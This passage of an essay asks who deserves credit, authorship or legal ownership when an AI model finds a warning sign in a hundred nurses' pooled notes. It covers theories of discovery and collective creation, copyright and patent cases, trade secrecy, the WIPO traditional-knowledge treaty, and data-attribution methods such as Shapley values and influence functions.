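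The reply shows that the relation existed, but not that the nurses found it, and finding it was most of the work. If the notes mention 1,000 kinds of detail, there are 499,500 pairs that might predict something, and most of them will predict nothing. Picking out a pair that does is a contribution, and no nurse made it. In the heights example, somebody had already decided to look for the average. Besides, if helping to make the relation true were enough for authorship, the patients would have a better claim than the nurses, because they left their lunches.

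The nurses did do more than the patients, because they noticed things. *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, by Duede and Friedman, gives two cases that help show how much noticing matters. In 1974 farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army. On Duede and Friedman's account the farmers did not discover it, because a discoverer has to reveal or bridge a gap in what people know, and they had only exposed the pieces by accident. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year PhD student, discovered the first pulsar after noticing a recurring irregularity in the chart from a radio telescope. She could not explain it, but she saw that it was unlike the rest of the sky and gathered more data.

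A nurse who wrote "asked the time again" falls between the farmers and Bell Burnell. She thought the question worth recording, but she did not see that it recurred across patients and needed explaining. An older nurse who had come to check on such patients more often, without knowing why, would be closer to Bell Burnell. The argument for treating the contributors as authors is therefore strongest where they had tacit knowledge that the model only put into words, and weakest where nobody held the pattern even tacitly.

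The premise that nobody else supplied anything is false, because the model had to learn from a vast number of other people's sentences that "left half her lunch" and "didn't finish her meal" mean much the same. The training process also contributed something, and Duede and Friedman argue that an AI system can be a discoverer. Their example is online bin packing, a puzzle in which a program must fit items of various sizes into as few containers as possible, placing each one without knowing what comes next. Researchers had a language model write candidate rules for choosing a container. Another program scored the rules, and the best ones went back into the model's prompt. After about a million rounds, the system produced a rule that nobody had considered. Duede and Friedman credit the system with the discovery because the researchers could not have found the rule without it, though they deny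 that this makes it a scientist or a fit candidate for a prize.

Scientists who discussed the argument with Duede and Friedman objected that a discoverer needs the standing to present a finding to other scientists. The two concede that present systems typically lack it, but they regard this as a historical accident. They may be right about discovery, but the reply works less well for authorship, because an author has to answer for the claim, and critics can't hold a system to a claim if it has no standing of any kind. The warning sign is also a less clear case than bin packing, because nobody had posed the problem and no program was scoring the answers. The sentence was a little like the farmers' clay until the ward manager realised that it was news.

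### Creation by a collective

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, think it is misleading to look for the one creator of a model's output. Their framework, collective-centred creation, treats the output as the work of a collective whose members have larger or smaller claims to credit. The members can include users, the people whose work the model was trained on, and the model itself. Developers seldom qualify, because they build a system that can produce such outputs but don't make any particular output themselves.

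The size of a claim depends on several features, each a matter of degree. None of them is necessary or sufficient for being a creator. The table shows how they apply to the nurses, consistent with how Khosrowi and colleagues treat producers of training data in general.

| Feature | Question to ask | One nurse | All hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and non-redundancy | Would the output have been different without the contribution? | No | Yes |
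| Control | Could the contributor have steered the output? | No | Very little |
| Originality | Is the contribution new, and the contributor's own? | Slightly | To some degree |
| Time and effort | How much of the work was it? | Very little | A great deal |
| Leadership and independence | Did the contributor pursue this result, without detailed guidance? | No | No |
| Directness | Did the contribution shape this output, or only make it possible? | Only made it possible | Only made it possible |

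The directness of a contribution determines how much the other features count. In one example, a friend lends a painter a studio rent-free. She could not paint without it, but he has no influence on what any painting looks like, so he gets little credit for the paintings even though he is indispensable. Contributors to a model are usually in a similar position.

The first row of the table leads to an awkward result. Any 60 of the hundred nurses would have been enough, so removing any one nurse's notes changes nothing. Each nurse, considered alone, is therefore irrelevant to the insight, even though it would not exist without them as a group.

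Khosrowi and colleagues discuss redundant contributors, but in cases where little is at stake. A man who posts 27 ordinary pictures of his cat makes no recognisable difference to the cats that an image generator produces. When a copywriter has ChatGPT produce headlines for a Mexican restaurant, the text resembles that of countless other restaurants, and they remark that it may be "unclear who even has a plate" when credit is shared out. That uncertainty is easy to accept because the headlines are as generic as their sources. The warning sign is new and might save lives, so it merits considerable credit, but no nurse qualifies for any under the one-at-a-time test.

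One solution is to give the hundred undivided credit together, which fits the framework's idea that the collective creates. Another is to change the test for whether someone contributed. When a candidate wins by thousands of votes, no single vote made the difference, but it would be odd to conclude that none of her voters helped to elect her. Each belonged to many possible groups of voters that were just large enough to elect her. Likewise, if 60 nurses are enough and 59 are not, every nurse is indispensable to a great many groups of 60. The same idea can be a starting point for calculating each person's share of the credit.

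Redundancy also has a value that the framework leaves out. Scientists do not consider an experiment worthless because it repeats an earlier one, and the warning sign is credible because so many nurses recorded it independently. In the invented figures, the excess of deteriorations is about five times the typical chance variation among the patients of 60 nurses, and nearly seven times among the patients of all hundred. The other 40 nurses were not needed to find the pattern, but their notes make it more certain that the pattern is real.

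People whose work is distinctive have a stronger claim under the framework. Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M, complained that Copilot, a tool that writes code, responded to a short prompt with large chunks of his copyrighted code. Khosrowi and colleagues say that if a version of Copilot trained without Davis's code could not have produced anything as useful, he has a strong claim to be a co-creator. They think even a weaker claim could entitle someone to credit, or to a say in whether a model may use their work.

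They distinguish creators from authors. A student who gets ChatGPT to write his essay on climate justice may be its co-creator, because he thought up clever prompts and stitched the passages together. But he is not its author, because he does not understand the argument and so controlled only the essay's length and tone. Similarly, the nurses could be co-creators of the warning sign without any of them being its author.

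### Credit without authorship

Credit is public recognition of a contribution, and people can deserve it without being authors. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models can deprive people of credit they deserve. In its example, a scholar asks a model for help with an argument and uses the paragraph it produces. The paragraph closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by someone called Smith, which she has never read. The model names no source, so Smith gets no citation. Earp and colleagues call this break in the chain of scholarly credit the provenance problem.

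Even unintentional plagiarism can do two wrongs. The person who reuses an idea receives credit she hasn't earned, and the person who had the idea loses credit she has earned. If the scholar publishes all her prompts, the model's raw output and her edits, readers can see what she contributed, so she no longer takes credit for the rest. But Smith still gets no credit, because nothing in the disclosure mentions her. Readers lose something too. If a critic found a mistake in Smith's paper in 1978 and somebody repaired it in 1981, people who don't know the idea is Smith's will miss both the criticism and the repair.

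The strength of Smith's complaint depends on whether her paper affected the output. Earp and colleagues contrast her paper with the Bible, which appears so often in training data that a model may reproduce it word for word, and with a well-known paper in a small field, which probably had some influence on any output that repeats its main ideas. A single obscure article might have had no influence, and the model might have produced the same idea by chance. If Smith did lose credit, it is hard to say who wronged her, because the scholar acted in good faith and it would be absurd to punish a language model or accept its apology.

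Unlike Smith, none of the nurses had the idea, so none of them lost credit for having it. They could still deserve credit for something else, and the history of science has many people who earned credit for results they could not have stated. Habgood-Coote describes how Gaspard de Prony had political refugees and unemployed hairdressers prepare mathematical tables by repeated addition and subtraction, which Prony claimed was all the mathematics they knew. Robert Boyle's laboratory assistants did almost all of the experimental work, and Boyle published it under his name alone. Habgood-Coote holds that anyone who puts practical or intellectual labour into a piece of research deserves some credit for it.

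The nurses differ somewhat from Prony's workers, who were calculating for the tables, because the nurses were writing for the next shift. Habgood-Coote distinguishes the people who carry out a piece of research from those whose earlier work it builds on, and thinks the latter should be cited. A similar acknowledgment would suit the nurses. The hospital could note alongside the warning sign that it comes from the notes of a hundred nurses on its wards. This would restore the credit that a bare statement about AI use leaves out, without anyone having to work out individual shares. Other hospitals would also learn that all the evidence comes from one place, whose routines, such as when lunch is served, may be unusual.

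A citation like this is possible because the hospital knows whose notes the model learned the pattern from. With a chatbot trained on much of the web, often nobody knows whose writing a pattern came from. AI can blur the record even within a small team. In work reported by Northeastern Global News, Christoph Riedl and colleagues warn that software that tidies up meeting notes may reorganise the argument so that credit for an idea moves from one person to another. They call this "contribution dissolution".

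### Papers with thousands of authors, or none

Physicists have the most extreme practice of shared authorship. In 2015 a paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed 5,154 authors, drawn from the membership of two large experiments. Habgood-Coote notes that many of them had not worked on the research or the text, or even read the paper. A significant number had died. Such a list can give people credit, but a reader cannot tell from it who would defend the result.

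Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg, philosophers whose work Habgood-Coote discusses, treat responsibility as the main test of authorship. In their view only Prony, perhaps with the mathematicians who helped him, was the author of the tables, because he controlled the methods and could defend or correct the results. Some modern research has no such person, since a drug trial or a climate model may depend on specialists at many institutions, none of whom can vouch for the whole. Kukla's *Author TBD* (2012) argues that such medical research is "in an important sense unauthored".

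Habgood-Coote thinks this is half right. Such papers have no authors if authors are the people who answer for a paper, but hundreds if authors are the people who did the work. He proposes replacing the title of author with four roles: contributors did some of the work, writers wrote the text, a spokesperson deals with criticism and retractions, and a guarantor vouches that the claims are true. A role can stay empty. In his own paper, he names 40 other people as contributors and only himself in the remaining roles.

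The warning sign fits this scheme well. The nurses are contributors, or at least a source to cite. Once the ward manager has checked the sign, she or the hospital can be its guarantor and spokesperson. No one is the writer at first, because Habgood-Coote expects writers to believe and know what they write, but the manager can become the writer by rewriting the sentence herself. This description leaves out nothing important, although it does not name an author.

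Under the guidelines that many medical journals follow, as they stood in 2018, an author must contribute substantially to the research, help draft or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. If a team divides these tasks so that nobody does all four, the paper has no author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. *Nature* asked scientists that year to mention their use of such tools in the methods or acknowledgements.

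Accounts of results found by AI tend to credit the system with the finding but reserve authorship for people. In their 2026 paper on Co-Scientist, Gottweis and colleagues describe the system as the source of the hypotheses, but all the paper's authors are human. Northeastern Global News credits AI with disproving a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart. It adds that there was no single mathematician to congratulate, though people had guided the search and the AI had learned from human work. Those people go unnamed, much as the nurses would if the hospital announced only that its AI had found a warning sign.

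### Statements that a group adopts

A group can also adopt words that one member came up with. The women who chose the name "sexual harassment" did so after one of them suggested it. In 2020 people who were still ill months after catching Covid-19 found one another online and compared symptoms. One of them, Elisa Perego, coined "long Covid" as a hashtag that May, and other patients adopted it and pressed doctors to recognise the condition. But the claim that such an illness existed came from many patients, who also argued for it in public, so they have a good case for being its joint authors.

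A language model can supply the words in a process like this. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains the procedure. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. Another predicts from each person's opinion how she would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the group sees.

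The participants themselves then rank the drafts and write criticisms of the top-ranked one. The system uses these criticisms to produce revised drafts, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give the minority more weight than its share.

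This case is about as strong as any for calling a group the author of text that a machine wrote. The participants supply the opinions, shape the text's form through their criticisms, and endorse the result by choosing it. But a statement can win without every member accepting it, and once the group disperses there may be nobody left to answer for it.

The hospital could do something similar by asking the nurses to rank and criticise drafts of the warning sign. This would work for whatever they knew tacitly. A nurse who had been looking in on such patients more often might recognise her own habit in the sentence. But while participants can judge whether a statement expresses their own opinion on the voting age, a nurse who has seen four such patients cannot judge whether the sign is real. The nurses' vote would not change how likely the patients were to get worse, and most nurses who voted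 for the sign would only be trusting whoever had checked the figures.

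## Whether the law lets anyone own an insight

Suppose another hospital hears about the warning sign and starts checking on patients who leave their lunch. If someone owned the warning sign, they could stop that hospital from using it or charge for permission. In most countries, nobody has such a right over an insight itself, even if they are clearly its author. But someone can own a text that states the insight, and it is often possible to keep the insight secret.

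### Words and facts

Copyright gives an author control over the copying of a work. Section 102(b) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code excludes ideas, principles and discoveries from that protection, however an author describes them. Lawyers call this the idea-expression rule, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires its members to follow it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991) applied the rule to facts that one company had collected and another had copied. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 listings. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, offered to pay for the listings. Rural refused, but Feist used them anyway, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

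Rural still lost because copyright requires originality, meaning that the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. The Court held that facts do not originate with anyone. Census takers, for example, find the population figures and write them down. Someone who selects or arranges facts in an original way can have copyright in the selection or arrangement, but in an alphabetical list of every subscriber, neither is original. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some lower courts had treated the hard work of collecting facts as enough for copyright.

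The Court also said that 100 uncopyrightable facts "do not magically change their status when gathered together", which fits the example of the hundred nurses fairly well. The warning sign is a fact about patients, so copyright leaves everyone free to use it. The wording of a long note might be original enough for copyright, but US law generally treats an employer as the author of what its staff write for their jobs, so the hospital would probably own that copyright. Whether a developer needs permission to train a model on such wording is a separate dispute about copying.

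### Joint authors and human authors

The nurses might still claim joint authorship of the sentence the model produced, but US courts make joint authorship hard to establish. In the Ninth Circuit case *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), Jefri Aalmuhammed claimed to be a joint author of Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*. He presented evidence that he had rewritten parts of the script, created at least two scenes, directed Denzel Washington and other actors on set, and translated Arabic for the subtitles. The credits listed him, far down, as "Islamic Technical Consultant". The court accepted that his contributions were valuable and that he might have held copyright in some of them separately, but it ruled that he was not an author of the film.

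The court said that control is the most important factor in many cases, and Lee was free to ignore everything Aalmuhammed suggested. The court also looked for outward signs that the parties meant to be co-authors, such as the joint billing of Gilbert and Sullivan, and found none. A further factor is whether the work's appeal depends on both contributions so that their shares in it can't be separated. That factor would favor the nurses, but they had no control over the model's sentence and did not know the model would write it.

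The model cannot be the author either. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture and listed his software, the Creativity Machine, as the only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Under the Copyright Act, a copyright is property that the author owns as soon as the work exists, it usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a surviving spouse or children can inherit certain rights. The judges reasoned that these provisions together make sense only if authors are human. They did not treat any single provision as a requirement for authorship, since married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even where the law barred them from owning property. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that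 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The judges did not decide this, because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office announced its conclusion that copyright can cover an AI system's output only where a human author has determined enough of the expression. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the report as finding that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control.

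People who write prompts are contesting this. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) describes the case of Jason Allen, who won a Colorado art prize with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney. In July 2026 he was asking a federal court to overturn the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. Brumfiel's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) covers a dispute over a popular cartoon character that someone created with seven prompts. These cases matter a good deal for pictures but little for insights. If the ward manager won a case like Allen's, she would own one sentence, and anyone could give the same warning in other words. She might not even own the sentence, because courts can refuse to protect the wording of a fact that people can state in only a few ways.

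### Inventors

A patent comes closer to covering an insight, because it protects an invention however anyone describes it. But it does not cover laws of nature. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court invalidated a patent on using the level of a drug's by-products in a patient's blood to guide the dose, because the patent added only routine steps to a natural law. The warning sign seems to reflect a natural law too. A new monitoring device that used the sign might qualify for a patent, and the device would then need an inventor.

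Under US law, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention, meaning she formed in her mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which the US Patent and Trademark Office wrote for its examiners, explains that the test depends on whether the person can describe the invention in detail, because otherwise she cannot prove that she had it in mind.

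Unwitting contributors fail this test. The younger nurses had no idea of the sign, let alone of a device. An older nurse who acted on the sign without knowing why would also fail, because she could not have described it. The nurses could not be joint inventors either. A joint inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, her contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and she must do more than explain what is already well known. Supplying information does not count. The USPTO cites an 1853 decision about Samuel Morse, the telegraph's inventor, which held that it made no difference whether he learned what he needed from books or from talking to experts.

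The guidance, issued in November 2025, replaced a February 2024 version that used the joint-inventor test for people working with AI. The USPTO now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, even when they generate ideas, and asks only whether a human conceived the invention. The guidance does not cover cases where the AI supplies the complete idea. Co-Scientist's suggestion of KIRA6 for leukaemia named both the drug and the disease, and a new medical use for a known drug is patentable. It is unclear whether a researcher who reads such a suggestion has conceived the idea or only learned it. If she only learned it, there is no inventor and nobody can have the patent. Examiners may seldom notice, though, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named as inventors on an application are the inventors.

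### Control without ownership

Trade secrecy is the most obvious way to control an insight that nobody owns. In the United States and the European Union, the law protects information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder need not be an author or inventor, so an insight with neither can still be a trade secret. The hospital could tell only staff who needed to know, bind them to confidentiality, and sell an alarm system based on the sign. A nurse who then told a friend at another hospital about a pattern in her own notes might be breaking the law.

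This protection ends when the secret becomes public, and it does not prevent anyone from finding the same thing independently. Since the notes of any 60 nurses were enough, another hospital's notes might well be enough too, although only someone with another large pool of notes could try.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps, though they bind only the people who agree to them. Before handing over the notes, the hospital can require the developer to keep the model's findings confidential and use them only for the hospital. A developer with more bargaining power can insist on the reverse, and in either case the nurses don't need to sign the contract.

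A 1996 European Union directive also created a property right in databases. Someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them for 15 years. This resembles the doctrine that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Feist*. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the right in a case about British horse racing, ruling that money spent on creating the data does not count towards the required investment. A hospital would therefore have to argue that its nurses were recording facts that already existed, which seems a fair description of noting that a patient left half a lunch. Even if the hospital won, the right would cover the notes but not the conclusions drawn from them, so a rival that read about the warning sign in a newspaper could use it.

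All of this favours whoever holds the pooled notes. A single nurse cannot keep the sign secret, because she does not know it. She has little to bargain with, since the model could find the sign without her notes, and it was the hospital that invested in the database.

### Knowledge that belongs to a community

The main exception is for traditional knowledge, such as what generations of healers have learned about the uses of a plant. Often nobody knows who discovered it, and it may be too old for a patent. In May 2024 the members of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, adopted a treaty on genetic resources (such as plants, animals and microbes) and the traditional knowledge associated with them.

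The treaty requires member countries to make patent applicants disclose where their knowledge came from, but it doesn't make a community the owner of what it knows. If an invention is "based on" the traditional knowledge it covers, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided that knowledge. "Based on" means that the knowledge was necessary for the invention and that the invention depends on it. An applicant who doesn't know who provided the knowledge must name its source, such as a scientific article or a database, and one who knows neither must declare that. Applicants must make a similar disclosure about the origin of genetic resources.

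Enforcement is light. According to WIPO's summary, patent offices have no duty to check whether a disclosure is true. Applicants normally get a chance to correct an omission, and a country may not cancel a patent solely because the disclosure is missing, unless there was fraud.

The treaty needs 15 parties to enter into force, and by July 2026 only Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru had joined, according to *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty* by Wendland, who was a director at WIPO for many years. He reports strong resistance from the United States and some other industrialised countries, though about 35 national and regional disclosure rules already exist.

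Nurses at one hospital are not a local community in the treaty's sense, and the warning sign has nothing to do with genetic resources. But a similar rule would suit them. Under such a rule, the community's knowledge must have been necessary, but nobody has to show that a particular healer's was. The hundred nurses meet that requirement as a group, even though no single nurse's knowledge was necessary.

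AI may make it easier to satisfy the rule without naming anyone. Margo Bagley of Emory University told a September 2026 meeting, which the United Nations health agency WHO helped to organise, that AI could speed up drug discovery from traditional medicine but make the knowledge holders' contributions harder to trace (WHO, 2026). If a model has learned about a plant from thousands of texts, an applicant who uses its suggestion could honestly declare that she does not know whose knowledge it was. The treaty provides for a review four years after it takes effect, which will cover new technologies.

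### Free to use, if anyone tells you

If other hospitals use the warning sign, the nurses lose nothing and patients may live who would otherwise have died. The U.S. Supreme Court made the general argument in *Feist*. The Court acknowledged that letting others use the results of a compiler's work without paying may seem unfair, but it called this "neither unfair nor unfortunate", because copyright exists to advance knowledge, which people do by building on one another's facts. Swanson did not need anyone's permission to connect fish oil with Raynaud's disease. If someone had owned each finding he used, one refusal could have stopped him. An insight drawn from a hundred people could have a hundred owners, any of whom might refuse.

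The Ninth Circuit similarly worried that directors would stop asking for advice if useful advice made the adviser a co-owner of the film. Ownership would not lead the nurses to write more notes either, since they write them for the next shift. That is less obviously true of people who answer strangers' questions online, who could stop. The consultancy ML Strategies reports that the Copyright Office saw no case for giving AI-generated content additional protection.

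Someone could accept all of this and still object that an insight is free only to those who hear about it. *Feist* illustrates the problem. Rural had its customers' details because nobody could get a telephone without handing them over, and a lower court later found that it had refused to license them in order to extend its monopoly to yellow pages advertising. Feist could copy the listings anyway only because a state regulation required Rural to publish a directory every year. If no such rule applies to what a model finds, the hospital or developer that holds the pooled notes can sell the alarms and keep the reason for them secret, which gives it most of what an owner would have. The nurses get no share of the money and may never learn what their notes revealed.

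This is a good argument against secrecy, and perhaps for payment, but a poor one for giving the nurses ownership. A property right divided among a hundred people could keep the sign from other hospitals as effectively as secrecy. A duty to publish, like the one in Kansas, would deal with the secrecy. Payment does not have to depend on ownership either. Aalmuhammed lost his claim to be an author, but the Ninth Circuit sent his separate claim for the reasonable value of his work back to the lower court. But he had expected payment for that work. The nurses have already been paid their wages, and most people who write online expect nothing, so a claim like his would probably fail for them. If lawmakers created a new right to payment, someone would have to work out what the notes were worth.

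## Measuring what each person contributed

Paying the nurses for what their notes contributed would require a number for each nurse's contribution. Attribution means measuring how much each contribution influenced a model's output. Whether influence earns pay is a separate question, but a payment rule based on influence can only be as good as the measurements.

### Leaving one person out

The most direct method is to train the model again without one person's notes and see what changes. Let N be the whole set of contributors, and let V(S) be the value of the model that a developer gets by training on the notes of some group S. In the nurses' case, V(S) is 1 if that model finds the warning sign and 0 if it does not. The leave-one-out score of nurse i is

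V(N) − V(N ∖ {i}),

where N ∖ {i} means everyone except her.

Since any 60 of the 100 nurses are enough, each nurse scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the scores add up to 0. If the hospital had employed only 60 nurses, removing any one of them would have made the model miss the sign. Each would have scored 1, and the scores would have added up to 60, although the total to share was only 1.

A finer measure of value reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose V is how far the deteriorations exceed what chance would explain. In the invented figures, the excess is 6.667 times the typical chance variation with a hundred nurses and 6.633 times with 99. Each nurse then scores about 0.033, and the hundred scores add up to about 3.3, half the total value.

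With real data sets, too, one contributor's effect on a large pool tends to be small. The experiments in *DU-Shapley* (2023), which values whole data sets, therefore measured what each contributor added to a randomly chosen pool instead of the full one.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. Imagine that the nurses hand over their notes one at a time, in random order, and that the developer retrains the model after each. At some point one more set of notes lets the model find the sign, and the nurse who supplied it is decisive in that order. Her Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which she is decisive. More generally, it is the average value that a person adds when she joins:

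φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the share of person i, n is the number of contributors, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include her. |S| is the number of people in S, and an exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to that number. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S join before her, and the second is what she adds to that group.

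*Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Two people who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- The shares add up to the value of the whole.
- If the value is the sum of two parts, such as scores on two tests, each person's share is the sum of her shares in the parts.

*Data Shapley* (2019) applied the rule to machine learning and rejected leave-one-out because it does not satisfy fairness conditions of this kind. Many other rules become possible if the shares need not add up to the total. These rules can still help a developer find bad data, which requires only a ranking, but anyone dividing a fixed sum of money needs shares that add up to it.

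In the nurses' case, whoever joins 60th is decisive. Each nurse is equally likely to be in that position, so each gets 1/100. The formula gives the same answer. A nurse is decisive only when joining a group of exactly 59 others. There are 99!/(59! × 40!) such groups, and each has a weight of 59! × 40!/100!. The product is 99!/100!, or 1/100.

Now suppose only one nurse recorded which patients went to intensive care. The model cannot find the sign without her notes, and it still needs 60 sets of notes in all.

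1. If she joins in any of the first 59 positions, the pool is still too small when she arrives, and whoever joins 60th is decisive.
2. If she joins in position 60 or later, at least 59 colleagues are already there, and her notes complete the set. That happens in 41 of the 100 positions, so her share is 0.41.
3. The other 99 nurses divide the remaining 0.59 equally, which gives each about 0.006.

The third figure is the product of two probabilities. One of the 99 is decisive only if she joins exactly 60th (probability 1/100) and the indispensable nurse is among the 59 before her (probability 59/99), which gives 0.00596. The indispensable nurse gets about 69 times as much credit as a colleague. Under leave-one-out, she would have received all the credit and the others none, though her notes would have been useless without 59 of theirs.

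The shares depend heavily on who counts as a contributor, which the formula does not specify. The developer is indispensable too. If it were added to the original hundred nurses, it would be decisive in 41 of 101 positions and would receive about 41 per cent, leaving the nurses to divide the rest.

Copying causes a similar problem. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that identical data receive equal shares, so a company that duplicates a data set can claim half of its value. The nurses could lose more than half. If a company copied all hundred sets of notes and entered them as its own single contribution, that contribution would be decisive whenever it joined before the 60th nurse. This happens in 60 of the 101 possible positions, so the company would receive 59 per cent of the value despite adding nothing. The paper proposes a variant of the rule that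 accounts for which data derive from which.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle. The nurses' shares are easy to work out only because one simple rule fixes the value of every possible group. With a real model, someone would have to train and test a version for each group, and n people form 2<sup>n</sup> groups. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, calculate that this takes about a million versions for 20 contributors and 10<sup>15</sup> for 50. A hundred nurses would require about 10<sup>30</sup>. Researchers can estimate the shares from a random sample of groups, but that still means training thousands of models.

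### Estimates from a model that already exists

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics. The idea is to estimate how the model's adjustable numbers would have shifted if one training example had counted slightly less, and then how that shift would have changed the output. The score is

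I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ\*)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z, θ\*)

- z is a training example, such as one nurse's note, and z′ is the output to explain, such as the sentence stating the warning sign.
- θ\* is the full list of the model's adjustable numbers at the end of training.
- L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a piece of text a low probability.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if each adjustable number rose slightly.
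- H is the Hessian, a table of how those slopes, averaged over all the training examples, change as the numbers move. Its inverse, H<sup>−1</sup>, converts a push on the numbers into the distance they would travel.
- The raised T turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication produces a single score.

In a model with only one adjustable number, the score is the product of two slopes divided by the curvature. If the slope is −2 for the note and −3 for the output, and the curvature is 4, the score is (−3) × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5. The score is positive because the same change in the number makes both the note and the output more likely, so removing the note would make the output less likely.

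A model with a billion adjustable numbers has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert, so researchers either leave it out or approximate it. One common approximation, K-FAC, builds it layer by layer from much smaller tables.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop before that. Because influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect, they share its main weakness. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so if each nurse scores close to zero, the hundred together may too, even though the sign would disappear without them. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that the estimate can be inaccurate for groups, because removing many examples may change the model's parameters a lot.

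Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, developed a method that comes closer to the results of real retraining. It has five steps:

1. Replace the trained model with a straight-line approximation that is accurate near its final numbers. This reduces it to logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a well-tested formula for leave-one-out effects.
2. Compress each gradient into a much shorter list by random mixing, which nearly preserves how the gradients compare with one another.
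3. Apply the formula to the compressed gradients.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results. This also helps with duplicated examples.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero.

For one model, the scores for an output z′ are

φ(z′)<sup>T</sup> (Φ<sup>T</sup>Φ)<sup>−1</sup> Φ<sup>T</sup> Q,

where φ(z′) is the compressed gradient of the output and Φ is a table of the compressed gradients of all the training examples. The middle term, (Φ<sup>T</sup>Φ)<sup>−1</sup>, does the job of the inverse Hessian. Q multiplies each example's score by one minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so an example the model has already mastered scores low.

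Park and colleagues tested TRAK by retraining models on random halves of the data and checking whether its scores predicted the resulting changes. On image classifiers and a small language model, TRAK did about as well as the best existing method with less than a hundredth of the computation. But TRAK works best with a handful of separately trained models, and even one extra training run is a major expense for the largest language models.

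Applying such methods to every output is expensive as well. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* that an accurate method for image generators takes two hours to trace one picture through 100,000 training images, while platforms typically charge users 5 to 10 cents a picture. They trained a faster system that imitates the slow one in seconds. But it learns only to rank the training images by influence, and a payment rule also requires the size of each image's influence.

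### Whether the scores are good enough to pay people

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran one of the most careful tests of influence functions on language models. They trained small models on a full collection of text, and others on the same collection without the sentences that could have taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern. When only the model trained on the full collection had learned it, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

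On average the methods favoured those sentences, but were unreliable in individual cases. For facts, at most 35 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. For models trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds mentioned only one half. The best results for grammar ranged from 30 to 86 per cent, depending on the pattern. The lowest was for sentences such as "the boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search found the right material every time.

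Some of the apparent misses may be real influence, since a model can learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". If so, the method is more accurate than it appears, but the list of people to pay would be much longer. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that using such scores could lead to unfair compensation. They also deliberately chose facts and patterns that particular sentences could plausibly teach. The warning sign emerges from many sentences together, so attributing it is probably harder than anything they tested.

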